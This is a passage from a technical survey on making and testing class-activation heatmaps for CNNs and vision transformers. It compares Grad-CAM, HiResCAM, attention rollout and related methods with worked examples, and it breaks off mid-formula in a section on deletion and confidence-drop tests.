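For Grad-CAM on a CNN, a sensible default is the last layer that still has a spatial grid. If global average pooling and one linear layer follow, the best choice is the set of feature maps that enters the pooling, because the heatmap then divides the logit among the cells. An earlier layer is reasonable when the evidence is smaller than a cell, but it needs a method that weights cells separately, such as HiResCAM or LayerCAM. In plain vision transformers, the grid is the same size at every depth, so an earlier layer adds no resolution.

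A paper should report which layer its heatmaps come from, because the choice can affect the results. *CASE* (2025) tested whether several methods gave distinct maps for different classes on DenseNet-201. They did at the final convolutional layer, and this result held when the network was retrained from five random starting points. The results were less consistent at the normalization layer that follows. *CASE* therefore recommends choosing the layer deliberately. But more distinct maps are not necessarily more faithful, since a network may use much of the same evidence for two similar classes.

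*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that results depended strongly on the layer for every method and measure it examined. For almost all methods, a test that changes pixels in order of importance gave its best results at layer 14, while stability under small changes to the image was generally best in later layers. The layer that looks best therefore depends on the measure used to choose it.

Researchers can guard against this by choosing the layer on separate images and then keeping it fixed, instead of picking the most convincing heatmap for each image. To make a map reproducible and its resolution clear, a paper should report:

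- the layer's exact name in the code, and whether the maps come from before or after normalization and the ReLU
- the size of the image entering the network, the size of the grid and the interpolation method
- any combination of layers or image copies, including how the software weighted them
- maps from at least one neighbouring layer for the same images and classes.

If changing the layer moves the hot region from a lesion to the edge of the image, the paper should show both maps and report a direct test of each region, such as altering it and measuring the change in the class score.

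## Making heatmaps for vision transformers

A vision transformer (ViT) has no convolutional feature maps, so researchers who use Grad-CAM on one have to choose which internal values to treat as feature maps. Some choices give a blank or misleading heatmap. Other methods build the heatmap from attention, the mechanism that moves information between parts of the image.

### From patches to a class score

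ViT-B/16, a widely used model, divides a 224 × 224 image into a 14 × 14 grid and represents each of the 196 patches by a token, a vector of 768 numbers. It adds one class token, which belongs to no patch and collects information about the whole image. The 197 tokens pass through 12 blocks, and the head computes the class scores from the class token alone.

In each block, every token first takes in a weighted average of information from all tokens through self-attention. A small network then processes each token separately. Both steps add their results to the token instead of replacing it, which is called a residual connection.

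The attention weights depend on a query vector and a key vector that the block computes for every token:

attention weights of a token = softmax( its query · every token's key / √d )

Here d is the number of entries in each key vector. The weights add up to 1 and set how much the token receives of each token's value vector, a third kind of vector. For example, the class token might take 0.7 of its new information from a dog's face and 0.3 from the grass. Each block has several attention heads, which do this in parallel with different weights.

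### Running Grad-CAM on patch tokens

Grad-CAM's usual steps apply once the patch tokens are arranged as feature maps:

1. Choose a location in the network and keep the 197 tokens there, with their gradients.
2. Drop the class token, which leaves 196 patch tokens.
3. Reshape them into a 14 × 14 grid, row by row, so that each of the 768 dimensions becomes a channel.
4. Weight the channels and combine them as in a CNN.

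Suppose the tokens had only two dimensions, with weights of 0.5 and −1. A patch token of (4, 1) would get a value of 2 − 1 = 1, and a token of (0, −3) would get 0 + 3 = 3. Because token values in a transformer can be negative, a negative weight can raise a patch's value as well as lower it. It cannot raise the value after a ReLU layer in a CNN, where activations are never negative.

People often choose the wrong location in step 1. If the head uses only the class token, changing a patch token after the last block cannot change any class score, so the gradient at that token is exactly zero, as Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) point out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. All the channel weights are then zero and the heatmap is blank. The same happens anywhere in the last block after self-attention, because the rest of the block processes each token separately.

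The latest usable location is just before the last self-attention step, where patch tokens can still affect the class token. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) uses the normalization layer at the start of the last block, which is also the standard choice in a popular Grad-CAM library. *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays* (2025) takes its activations and gradients from the last linear layer of the last block. That works if the head averages the patch tokens, but not if it uses only the class token.

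Another option is to use the class token's gradient as the channel weights. After the last block, this is roughly the same as applying the classifier to each patch token. The map is no longer blank, but it shows which patch tokens resemble the class rather than which ones affected the score.

Wall and colleagues drew maps of a wheaten terrier from every block of ViT-B/16, using several locations in each block and both kinds of weight. Some maps highlighted the dog, some its surroundings, and others looked almost inverted. Maps from intermediate blocks often looked more plausible than those from the last block. They count well over 100 possible maps for this one model, so the phrase "Grad-CAM on a ViT" does not specify which calculation was used. Yet 101 of the 175 papers in their audit cited only methods designed for CNNs.

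Grad-CAM++ is a poor choice for vision transformers. Nishankar and colleagues found that on ViT-B/16, the hottest point fell inside a box around the object in 93% of images with Grad-CAM, but only 49% with Grad-CAM++. A random point would fall inside the box about 61% of the time. They attribute the failure to the unstable ratio in the Grad-CAM++ formula, which becomes more unstable when attention connects all the tokens.

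### When a token does not describe its patch

In a CNN, a cell's receptive field grows gradually from layer to layer, but in a ViT, a patch token can take in information from anywhere in the image even in the first block. After several blocks, the token at a boat's hull may contain information about water on the other side of the image, so its place in the grid doesn't show where all of its information came from, only where the token started.

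How strongly this affects a heatmap depends on the architecture. In Nishankar and colleagues' test with Grad-CAM, Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, scored 100%. EfficientViT-B2, which uses a form of attention across the whole image that needs less computation, scored 55%. Nishankar and colleagues found that EfficientViT-B2 has a final 7 × 7 spatial feature map, although *HiLRP* (2026), which reports the same two scores, attributes the low one to the lack of such a map. In a smaller test on 20 images, Nishankar and colleagues found that the strength of EfficientViT-B2's features varied much less from place to place than in Swin, which suggests that mixing had blurred the locations.

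*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) found that tokens with an unusually large norm (the length of the vector) had lost information about their own patches. These tokens tend to appear in uninformative areas, such as plain background. A classifier given just one of them identified the image's class much more accurately than one given an ordinary patch token. The paper's hypothesis is that large, well-trained models reuse redundant patches to store information about the whole image.

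In an attention map, these artefact tokens appear as bright spots on empty sky or wall. They can also produce false hot spots in Grad-CAM, because a token with large values gets a large weighted sum. Normalizing the tokens first reduces the difference in size but does not restore the missing local information.

The proposed fix is to add register tokens, extra learned tokens in which the model can store global information. They pass through the blocks with the other tokens, and the model discards them at the end. *ViT-5* (2026), an updated ViT design, includes four by default. Heatmap software has to drop the registers as well as the class token. With a 14 × 14 grid and four registers, there are 201 tokens, so dropping only the class token leaves 200 for a grid that holds 196.

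Existing models may not need retraining with registers. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traced the large norms to a small set of neurons and moved those neurons' output to an extra token added after training. The results were comparable to those of models trained with registers.

To count artefact tokens, *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) treats tokens with the largest 2% of norms in each model as outliers. By that definition every model has outliers, about four per image on a 14 × 14 grid, so the count alone cannot show whether a model has a problem with artefacts. The paper also compares how similar the outliers and the other tokens are.

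### Raw attention and attention rollout

The simplest attention map takes the class token's attention weights in the last block, averages them over the heads and reshapes them into the patch grid. It needs no gradients, but it leaves out the mixing of information between tokens in earlier blocks.

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced for text models in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, combines all the blocks. For each block, let A be the matrix of attention weights averaged over heads, with one row for each receiving token. The identity matrix I represents the residual connection, through which each token keeps its own information:

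Â = 0.5 A + 0.5 I

rollout = Â(last block) × … × Â(second block) × Â(first block)

The heatmap is the class token's row of the result, without the class token's own entry. Each patch's value is found by multiplying the weights along every path from that patch to the class token, then adding the products.

Suppose a model has two blocks and two patches, boat and water. In the first block, the boat token attends only to water, and every other token attends only to itself. In the second block, the class token attends only to the boat token. Raw attention from the last block gives boat 1 and water 0. Under rollout, the boat token is half boat and half water after the first block, and the class token takes half of its content from the boat token in the second. Boat and water therefore each get 0.25, and the class token keeps 0.5.

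Rollout gives the same map for every class because it doesn't use the class score. It also weights all heads equally and leaves out the value vectors and the small networks between attention steps.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain a prediction, a debate that began with text classifiers. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention weights could often produce nearly the same output. In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that changing the weights separately for each example does not show that a trained model's own weights are arbitrary. They also argued that the answer depends on whether an explanation must be unique or only plausible.

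Chefer and colleagues object that attention weights reflect only queries and keys, not values. A patch with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5 contributes 0.5. The weights are also never negative, so they cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

One argument for using attention is that the weights are part of the model's computation. Abnar and Zuidema also found that the weights can be informative when combined across layers, as in rollout. They trained a small text model to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, then blanked out each word and measured how much the output changed. The rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for raw attention in the last layer and 0.71 for rollout. On a pretrained sentiment model, they compared the maps with gradients instead, and the correlations were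 only 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

Attention can be evidence about which parts of the input reached the class token, though the quality of that evidence varies between models. It cannot explain why a model chose "dog" over "cat", because the attention weights are the same for both.

### Adding gradients to attention

Chefer and colleagues make the map class-specific by weighting attention with gradients. Their 2020 method first calculates the relevance of each attention weight by passing the class score backwards through the network with special rules. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, replace this relevance with the attention weight itself:

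E = average over heads of ReLU( gradient × attention weight )

relevance = (I + E of the last block) × … × (I + E of the first block)

Suppose one of two attention heads gives a dog patch a weight of 0.6 and the other gives a cat patch 0.6, with no other weight on either patch. Averaging the heads gives both patches 0.3. If the "dog" score has gradients of 2 and −1 with respect to these two weights, multiplying each weight by its gradient and setting negative products to 0 before averaging gives the dog patch (1.2 + 0)/2 = 0.6 and the cat patch 0.

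The gradients matter more than the multiplication across blocks. In the 2020 paper, Chefer and colleagues removed pixels from most to least relevant and measured ViT-base's average accuracy on ImageNet, where lower accuracy indicates a better heatmap. Accuracy was 17.0% with the full method and 18.0% with a version that used only the last block. It was 20.1% with rollout, which combines all blocks but doesn't use gradients.

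Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), in *LeGrad*, use the gradient alone, without multiplying it by the attention weight:

LeGrad map = average over blocks of [ average over heads and receiving tokens of ReLU( ∂s / ∂A ) ]

For each block, s is the score the classifier would give the average of that block's tokens. LeGrad therefore partly explains scores that the model never outputs. Its advantage is that it usually suppresses artefact tokens that have high attention for every class, because their gradients are small.

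### Networks designed to localize

TS-CAM and Prompt-CAM change the network to make its maps more useful. TS-CAM (2021) trains a transformer to classify from its patch tokens, which gives a CAM-style map for each class. It then multiplies this map by the class token's attention, averaged over the blocks. A patch with a class value of 0.8 and an attention value of 0.1 gets 0.08 in the final map. The multiplication helps the map cover whole objects, but it isn't used to compute the class score, so the final map no longer divides that score among the patches.

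Prompt-CAM (2025) adds one learned token per class to a pretrained transformer and leaves the transformer unchanged. Each class's score comes from its own token, so each class has its own attention map. Separate attention heads can show separate traits, such as a bird's wing pattern and head colour. The general objections to reading attention as explanation still apply. In their review, Eshghi and colleagues name background control and the alignment of tokens with pixels as recurring difficulties for such methods.

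### Heatmaps for text prompts

CLIP converts an image and a text into one vector each and scores how similar the vectors are. Most of the methods above can use this similarity as the target score in place of a class score, which gives a heatmap for any phrase, such as "a photo of a dog".

Two methods were designed for CLIP:

- gScoreCAM (2022) is Score-CAM with top-k selection: it masks the image only for the channels that gradients rank highest.
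- Grad-ECLIP (2024) uses the gradient of the similarity score to weight the dimensions of each patch's value vector. It replaces the softmax attention weights, which often concentrate on a few patches, with a softer measure of how well the class token's query matches each patch's key.

Bousselham and colleagues compared several methods on the ViT-B/16 model from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. They measured how much the heatmaps overlapped with labelled points in OpenImagesV7, a collection of everyday photographs with nearly 6,000 classes. They also removed regions of ImageNet images in order of importance and measured the model's average accuracy.

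| Method | Overlap with labelled points (higher is better) | Accuracy as regions are removed (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.9% | 20.2% |
| Rollout | 8.8% | 23.0% |
| Grad-CAM, best layer | 8.7% | 22.9% |
| Chefer and colleagues, 2021 | 5.9% | 17.7% |
| TextSpan, which compares image features with the text | 9.4% | 14.3% |
| LeGrad | 48.4% | 14.0% |

LeGrad's overlap was five times TextSpan's, but the two scored almost the same on the removal test. Part of the difference in overlap may come from the threshold, which was fixed at 50% of the map's maximum. If an artefact token sets the maximum at 1 and the object reaches only 0.4, the whole object falls below the threshold even though the map ranks it above the rest of the background.

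Models such as BLIP connect text and image directly through cross-attention, which gives each word an attention weight for every image patch, and so a separate map for each word. Wall and colleagues note that cross-attention outputs one vector per word, so software cannot reshape the outputs into an image grid. It has to use the cross-attention weights or the image tokens that enter cross-attention. The zero-gradient trap can also recur here, because gradients for the other words may vanish in later layers if the score comes from the text's class token.

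### How the methods compare

Studies disagree about whether Grad-CAM or rollout works better on transformers, partly because they apply Grad-CAM to different things. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tested both on maps of defects in semiconductor wafers. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested seven methods on breast MRI scans, using a transformer that classifies each scan as malignant, benign or without a lesion. In the table, "deletion" means the average accuracy or confidence as the highlighted regions are removed.

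| Study | Model | Grad-CAM applied to | Measure | Grad-CAM | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nishankar and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | Tokens entering the last block | Hottest point in box (higher is better) | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Chefer and colleagues | ViT-base | Attention weights in the last block | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.341 | 0.201 |
| *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* | ViT-Tiny | Last encoder layer | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.492 | 0.221 |
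| Poolpol and colleagues | DINOv3-based, for MRI | Patch tokens | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.336 | 0.413 |

Chefer and colleagues treated attention heads as channels, so their result is weak evidence about Grad-CAM on patch tokens. In the wafer study, Grad-CAM did no better than a random map, which scored 0.480. The zero-gradient trap would produce this result if the maps came from the last layer's output and the classification head used only the class token. The ranking of methods also depended on the dataset. On MVTec, a set of photographs of defective products, raw attention and rollout both did worse than RISE, which measures the effect of random masks.

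Rollout has a clearer weakness on images with several classes. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) measured faithfulness by removing patches from least to most important and in the reverse order, then taking the difference between the two results. On ImageNet, rollout scored 0.27 and the paper's own method, BiCAM, which combines attention with gradients, scored 0.38. On PASCAL VOC images with two classes, rollout fell to 0.15 while BiCAM rose to 0.46. This is expected, since rollout cannot separate the two objects.

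In the MRI study, Grad-CAM and a version of rollout that weights attention by gradients both scored 0.336, where lower is better, compared with 0.417 for HiResCAM and 0.512 for a random map. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged each method's maps over the three classes, Grad-CAM's score worsened to 0.475, which was worse than ordinary rollout's. Its advantage therefore depended on information about the class. The classifier was right on only 57% of test scans, so the ranking may not hold for stronger models.

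Other medical results favour Grad-CAM, with one partial exception. *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) compared it with gradient-weighted rollout on blood cells and breast ultrasound. Grad-CAM on a DINO model gave the most faithful and best-localized maps, while the rollout maps were more scattered. *TransUNet-GradCAM* (2025) studied foot ulcers with a network that combines convolutions and a transformer. Grad-CAM's maps matched the wounds better, but rollout scored higher for faithfulness (−0.069 against −0.116). The difference was small and both scores were below zero, so neither map was a convincing guide to what the network used.

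For a ViT whose head uses only the class token, Grad-CAM at the start of the last block is a reasonable first choice, and a gradient-weighted attention map can serve as a check. If the two maps differ in a region, removing that region's tokens and measuring the change in the class score gives better evidence than either map.

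## Checking whether the map highlights regions the model ignores

Most CAM methods multiply each feature map by a single weight, but a classifier's head can treat parts of the map differently. It might count a response at the top of the image and ignore the same response at the bottom. A single weight can't represent that difference, so a heatmap can be hottest in a place that has no effect on the score. Draelos and Carin raised this objection to Grad-CAM in 2020, and it applies equally to Grad-CAM++, XGrad-CAM, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM.

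### A channel that the head only partly uses

Suppose a network has one channel of 2 × 2 cells, and its head is a linear layer with a separate weight for each cell.

| Cell | Activation | Head weight | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score is 2, and all of it comes from the top left. The head is blind to the bottom row, so changing the 3 at the bottom left to 0 or to 300 would leave the score at 2. The methods nevertheless give these maps (both cells on the right are always 0):

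| Method | Channel weight | Top left | Bottom left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | (2 + 2 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Ablation-CAM | (2 − 0) / 2 = 1 | 1 | 3 |
| XGrad-CAM | (1 × 2 + 3 × 0) / 4 = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| HiResCAM | None | 2 | 0 |

Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM produce the same map, which peaks in the cell the model ignores. A map can add up to the full score and still highlight the wrong place. XGrad-CAM's map adds up to the score of 2, as its conservation axiom requires, but three quarters of its heat is in the ignored cell.

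Changing the channel's weight would not fix the map. Any positive weight gives the same picture after rescaling, and a weight of zero or below leaves the map blank. Even the channel's exact Shapley value, which is 2, produces a map that peaks at the bottom left. Cai's alternative computes Shapley values for the cells instead of the channels, and gives 2 to the top left and 0 to every other cell. In a network with many channels, the other channels may cancel the false heat, but the method does not ensure this.

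HiResCAM avoids the problem by multiplying each activation by its own gradient:

HiResCAM value at cell x = Σₖ gₖ(x) × Aₖ(x)

In the example, the gradient is 2 in the top row and 0 in the bottom row, so only the top left is hot.

Grad-CAM can also leave out evidence the model used. In one of Draelos and Carin's photographs, Grad-CAM marked only a potted plant, while HiResCAM showed that other parts of the scene had also raised the "potted plant" score. This error is easy to miss because it makes a model that uses the background look as if it relied only on the object.

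### What the proof covers

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact for a network whose last feature maps go straight into one linear layer. Let wₖ(x) be the layer's weight for channel k at cell x, and let b be its bias:

score = b + Σₓ [ Σₖ wₖ(x) × Aₖ(x) ]

The gradient of the score with respect to each activation is that activation's weight, wₖ(x), so the expression in brackets is the HiResCAM value at cell x. These values add up to the score minus the bias, and setting all of a cell's activations to zero would lower the score by exactly that cell's value. Grad-CAM replaces wₖ(x) with its average over all cells, so its map no longer shows how much each cell contributes to the score.

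The proof holds only for the last convolutional layer of a network whose head is a single linear layer. It does not cover earlier layers, or VGG-16, which has nonlinear layers in its head. In those cases a gradient describes only the effect of small changes. If the score has levelled off, for example, HiResCAM can leave a region blank even though the prediction depends on it. Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient-based method that reliably produced class-specific maps with such a guarantee for every architecture and layer.

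The objection does not apply to the last feature maps of ResNet, GoogLeNet or DenseNet. These networks end in global average pooling and one linear layer, so all gradients within a channel are equal and HiResCAM gives the same heatmap as CAM and Grad-CAM. To make the methods differ, Draelos and Carin had to build variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without global average pooling. The objection does apply to earlier layers of the standard versions, because more convolutions follow.

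Because of this equivalence, Grad-CAM at the last layer of a network with global average pooling always agrees with CAM, so their agreement is not extra evidence. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* nevertheless recommends checking CAM maps from such networks against methods such as Grad-CAM or layer-wise relevance propagation, or against pathologists' annotations.

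### Measuring the difference on photographs

Draelos and Carin compared HiResCAM and Grad-CAM on PASCAL VOC 2012, using their modified networks. They measured the distance between each map and "the locations the model used". HiResCAM's distance was 0 for all 20 classes on both networks. On the ResNet variant, Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes.

HiResCAM's zero follows by definition, because the researchers identified the locations the model used by each cell's contribution to the score, which is what the HiResCAM map shows. This definition is reasonable for a linear head, since a cell's contribution matches the change in score when its activations are set to zero. But the result shows only that Grad-CAM's maps differ from HiResCAM's on these networks, and it does not test HiResCAM independently.

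People could see the differences. Draelos and Carin showed 42 online workers pairs of maps for 250 combinations of image and class, without saying which method had made which map. For dogs, 71% of answers called the Grad-CAM map bigger and 14% called the HiResCAM map bigger. Grad-CAM's maps also looked smoother or rounder for every class, and they overlapped slightly better with the objects overall. In one worked example, averaging the gradients gave more influence to channels that happened to cover more of the object, which may explain these differences. A map can therefore look more convincing because it extends beyond the regions the model used.

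### Chest CT scans and the wrong organ

In *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes*, Draelos and Carin (2021) applied both methods to AxialNet, a network that predicts which of 80 abnormalities a CT scan shows. AxialNet gives each slice a score for each abnormality and averages the slice scores. Averaging over H slices divides every gradient by H. Rescaling cancels this factor, so the proof still holds.

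For three lung findings (groundglass, opacity and aspiration), Grad-CAM highlighted the heart or the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. The two methods gave similar maps for great vessel atherosclerosis, interstitial lung disease and honeycombing.

Draelos and Carin hypothesize that the first three findings activate channels that respond to light grey tissue. The heart is a lighter grey than the lung next to it, so it activates these channels more strongly. The four-cell example works the same way if the top left is a lung with an activation of 1 and the bottom left is the heart with an activation of 3. The head counts light grey only in the lung, but Grad-CAM's map peaks at the heart.

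These six findings are selected examples, so they don't show how often Grad-CAM picks the wrong organ. The model's training also favoured HiResCAM, because it penalized HiResCAM heat outside the organs where each abnormality can occur. Draelos and Carin trained a second version without this penalty and measured how much of each method's highlighted region was inside those organs.

| Training | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
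|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 20.1% | 20.7% |
| With the penalty | 21.4% | 27.6% |

Without the penalty, the two methods had almost the same average share, although maps with equal averages can still differ. With the penalty, HiResCAM's share rose by 6.9 percentage points and Grad-CAM's by 1.3. Some of HiResCAM's rise was expected because the training directly targeted its figure. But HiResCAM values are contributions to AxialNet's score, so the network had shifted towards cells in the permitted organs, a change that Grad-CAM mostly failed to show.

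Heat on the wrong organ sometimes correctly shows what the model used. In the version without the penalty, HiResCAM marked fat in the body wall for great vessel atherosclerosis. Obesity is a risk factor for the disease, but a diagnosis should rest on the vessel. The network's predicted probability was 170% above average for an overweight patient, but only 108% above average for a thinner patient whose vessel was clearly diseased. This pattern fits a model that uses body fat as a shortcut, though two patients are weak evidence. With Grad-CAM alone, a reader could not tell whether heat on the body wall came from such a shortcut or from averaging the gradients.

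HiResCAM shows exactly which cells in the last layer contributed most, but not necessarily which pixels did. Draelos and Carin's claim that it shows exactly which parts of the scan contributed most is therefore too broad. AxialNet starts with a ResNet-18, whose final cells have receptive fields 435 pixels wide, wider than the 420-pixel slices. A hot cell over the lung can therefore contain information from the heart.

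### A network that cannot see the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the objection by building networks with a known blind region. They began with a theorem about a small network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU, max pooling and one linear layer. All its weights are random, except that the linear layer's weights for the lower half of the image are zero. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image is not black, including in the half that cannot affect the score. The lower bound on this expected value rises with the number of filters and the brightness of the image patch.

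The theorem is about an average over random networks. At any cell, the weighted sum of the feature maps is as likely to be negative as positive. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the average after it is positive. The theorem does not imply that every such network has heat in its blind half, or that the effect persists after training.

To test a trained network, Taimeskhanov and colleagues modified VGG-16 so that its last feature maps were 14 × 14 cells. They fixed the head's weights for the bottom nine rows at zero and trained the network on ImageNet. Cells in the top five rows have receptive fields that extend well down the image, so only the lowest 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, had no effect on the output. The network still classified well, with a top-5 accuracy of 87.0%, compared with 90.4% for the same design without the blind region.

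The team made two sets of 100 test images. Each image shows two animals of the same kind, one of them in the blind region. For one set, they joined the upper part of one ImageNet photograph to the lower part of another. For the other, they used an image generator to create pictures of one animal on top of another.

They measured each map's magnitude in the blind region as a percentage of its total magnitude, where magnitude is the square root of the sum of squared heat values. A correct map would score 0%.

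| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| HiResCAM | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage is the square root of the blind region's share of the squared heat, so a map with the same value everywhere would score 49%, the square root of 0.24. Grad-CAM's 22.7% means that only about 5% of its squared heat was in the blind region. Eigen-CAM did slightly worse than a uniform map, which makes sense for a method that ignores the class score. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM were only slightly better than Grad-CAM, so measuring the score directly instead of using gradients does not solve the problem.

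The test images make the error likely, because the second animal activates the same channels as the first. An ordinary photograph with empty ground at the bottom would probably produce less false heat. But the test images resemble real cases where a model uses only one of two similar objects, such as one of two nodules in a scan.

HiResCAM's 0% follows from its design, since the gradient is zero at every disconnected cell. But HiResCAM left the lowest 61% of the image blank, although only the lowest 24% had no influence on the score. Pixels in the 37% in between could affect the score through the receptive fields of cells higher up, but HiResCAM could never show that evidence at its true position. HiResCAM therefore avoids Grad-CAM's error of marking pixels that had no influence, but a blank area in its map does not prove that the model ignored the pixels there.

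### Two copies of the same class

Rao and colleagues had earlier tested a wider range of methods in a similar way. They passed each photograph in their 2 × 2 grids through the convolutional layers separately and gave each its own classification head. The head for the top-left photograph had no connection to the other three, so any heat on those three was certainly wrong. The bottom-right photograph showed the same class as the top-left one, which tested whether a method marked everything that looked like the class or only what the head could use.

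The score was again the share of positive heat in the correct quarter. A perfect map would score 1, and a map that split its heat equally between the two copies would score 0.5. Rao and colleagues produced 2,000 maps per method.

At the final layer, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM all highlighted both copies of the animal. Suppose a channel's gradient is 1 throughout the top-left quarter and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM averages the gradient and uses the result, 0.25, as the weight for the whole channel. If the channel's activation is 4 on both animals, the heatmap value is 1 on each, although only the top-left animal affects the score.

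LayerCAM, which weights each cell separately, did not credit the second copy. Integrated gradients and Input×Gradient also scored close to 1. Rao and colleagues did not test HiResCAM by name, but the Input×Gradient result is relevant to it because HiResCAM is the same calculation as Input×Gradient applied to the final feature maps. In their later study of seven CNNs, every CAM method except LayerCAM again credited both copies.

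Rao and colleagues replaced the ResNet's global pooling with four local heads to separate the photographs, so the ResNet results do not contradict the proof that Grad-CAM matches CAM on a standard ResNet. In a standard ResNet, both copies would raise the class score, and a faithful map would mark both.

Rao and colleagues describe a high score on their test as necessary but not sufficient. The test does not measure where the heat falls within the correct quarter, so a map that marked only the grass beside the animal would still get a perfect score.

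A method can also pass on one network and fail on another that computes the same function. Rao and colleagues show this for one version of layer-wise relevance propagation by adding a layer with two extra neurons. These neurons collect the activations from the disconnected photographs with opposite signs and then cancel out, so the network's output does not change. But the method counts only positive contributions, so it moves nearly all the heat to photographs that the head cannot use. HiResCAM at the final feature maps is unaffected by this change because its gradients depend only on the function that the later layers compute.

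### How much the objection matters in practice

An older check replaces a network's trained weights with random ones and looks for a change in the map. This only tests whether the map depends on the weights. Grad-CAM passes, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge, and this is one defence of the method. But the misplaced map in the four-cell example also depends on the weights, so passing the check doesn't show that a map highlights the right regions.

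A stronger defence is that many networks are not affected. Taimeskhanov and colleagues justify the single linear layer in their theorem by noting that this design has dominated since ResNet, but ResNet pools each feature map before that layer, which removes the differences between cells that cause the problem. The blind regions in both experiments are also artificial. The head of an ordinary VGG-16 may weight some places less than others, but it rarely ignores nine rows completely. The tests prove that the error can occur, but they don't measure how large it is in an unmodified network.

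Evidence from unmodified networks outside the proof's scope is mixed. HiResCAM had clearly lower infidelity than Grad-CAM in Buono and colleagues' comparison on VGG-16, but Grad-CAM did better in Poolpol and colleagues' test on breast MRI scans with a transformer. HiResCAM is therefore the safer choice where the proof applies, but not necessarily better elsewhere.

Recent papers sometimes leave HiResCAM out of their comparisons. *DD-CAM* (2026), for example, introduces a method for finding minimal sufficient explanations and compares it with six established methods on photographs and chest X-rays. Five of the six use one weight per channel, and the sixth is LayerCAM. Leaving out HiResCAM makes no difference at the last layer of a network with global average pooling. On other networks, beating those five methods doesn't show that a new method is better than one that weights each cell separately.

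Whether the objection applies to a particular heatmap depends on what follows the target layer:

| After the target layer | Can Grad-CAM misplace heat by averaging? | What HiResCAM provides |
|---|---|---|
| Global average pooling and one linear layer | No | The same map as Grad-CAM |
| One linear layer with a separate weight for each cell | Yes | The exact contribution of each cell |
| Further convolutions or several nonlinear layers | Yes | Zero heat at disconnected cells, but no guarantee elsewhere |

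In the last two cases, it is worth computing both maps and then setting every channel to zero in any region where they disagree. In the four-cell example, zeroing the bottom left cell leaves the score at 2, while zeroing the top left cell lowers it to 0.

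## Testing a map by removing or keeping pixels

Zeroing one disputed region shows whether the class score depends on it. To compare whole methods, researchers automate this test by hiding or revealing pixels in order of their heatmap values and recording how the model's confidence changes. Nobody has to mark the correct region first, so a map can score well for highlighting the road if the model answered "car" because of the road.

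### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced two tests that are now standard:

- Deletion removes pixels from the image, hottest first, and records the class probability after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve. A good map makes the probability fall quickly, so lower is better.
- Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, hottest first. Higher is better.

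Suppose a classifier gives "boat" a probability of 0.8, and we run a deletion test on two maps, removing a quarter of the pixels at a time in the order each map ranks them.

| Pixels removed | Probability with map A | Probability with map B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 25% | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 0 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Deletion score | 0.20 | 0.475 |

Map A is better, because the pixels it ranks first matter more to the classifier.

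The scores also depend on the classifier. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, Petsiuk and colleagues report a deletion score of 0.123 and an insertion score of 0.677 with ResNet-50, and 0.109 and 0.615 with VGG-16. Grad-CAM therefore looks better on deletion but worse on insertion with VGG-16. A less confident network has lower curves in both tests regardless of the map, so the scores can only rank maps of the same network.

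*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharper maps do better on the deletion test and more spread-out maps do better on the insertion test. It prefers deletion, which starts from the real image and at first stays close to it.

### Average drop and increase in confidence

The Grad-CAM++ paper used a simpler pair of tests, which keep the highlighted area instead of removing it. The software multiplies the image by the rescaled heatmap, so a pixel with a heat of 1 is unchanged, one with 0.5 is half as bright and one with 0 is black. For each image:

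drop = max(0, original confidence − masked confidence) / original confidence

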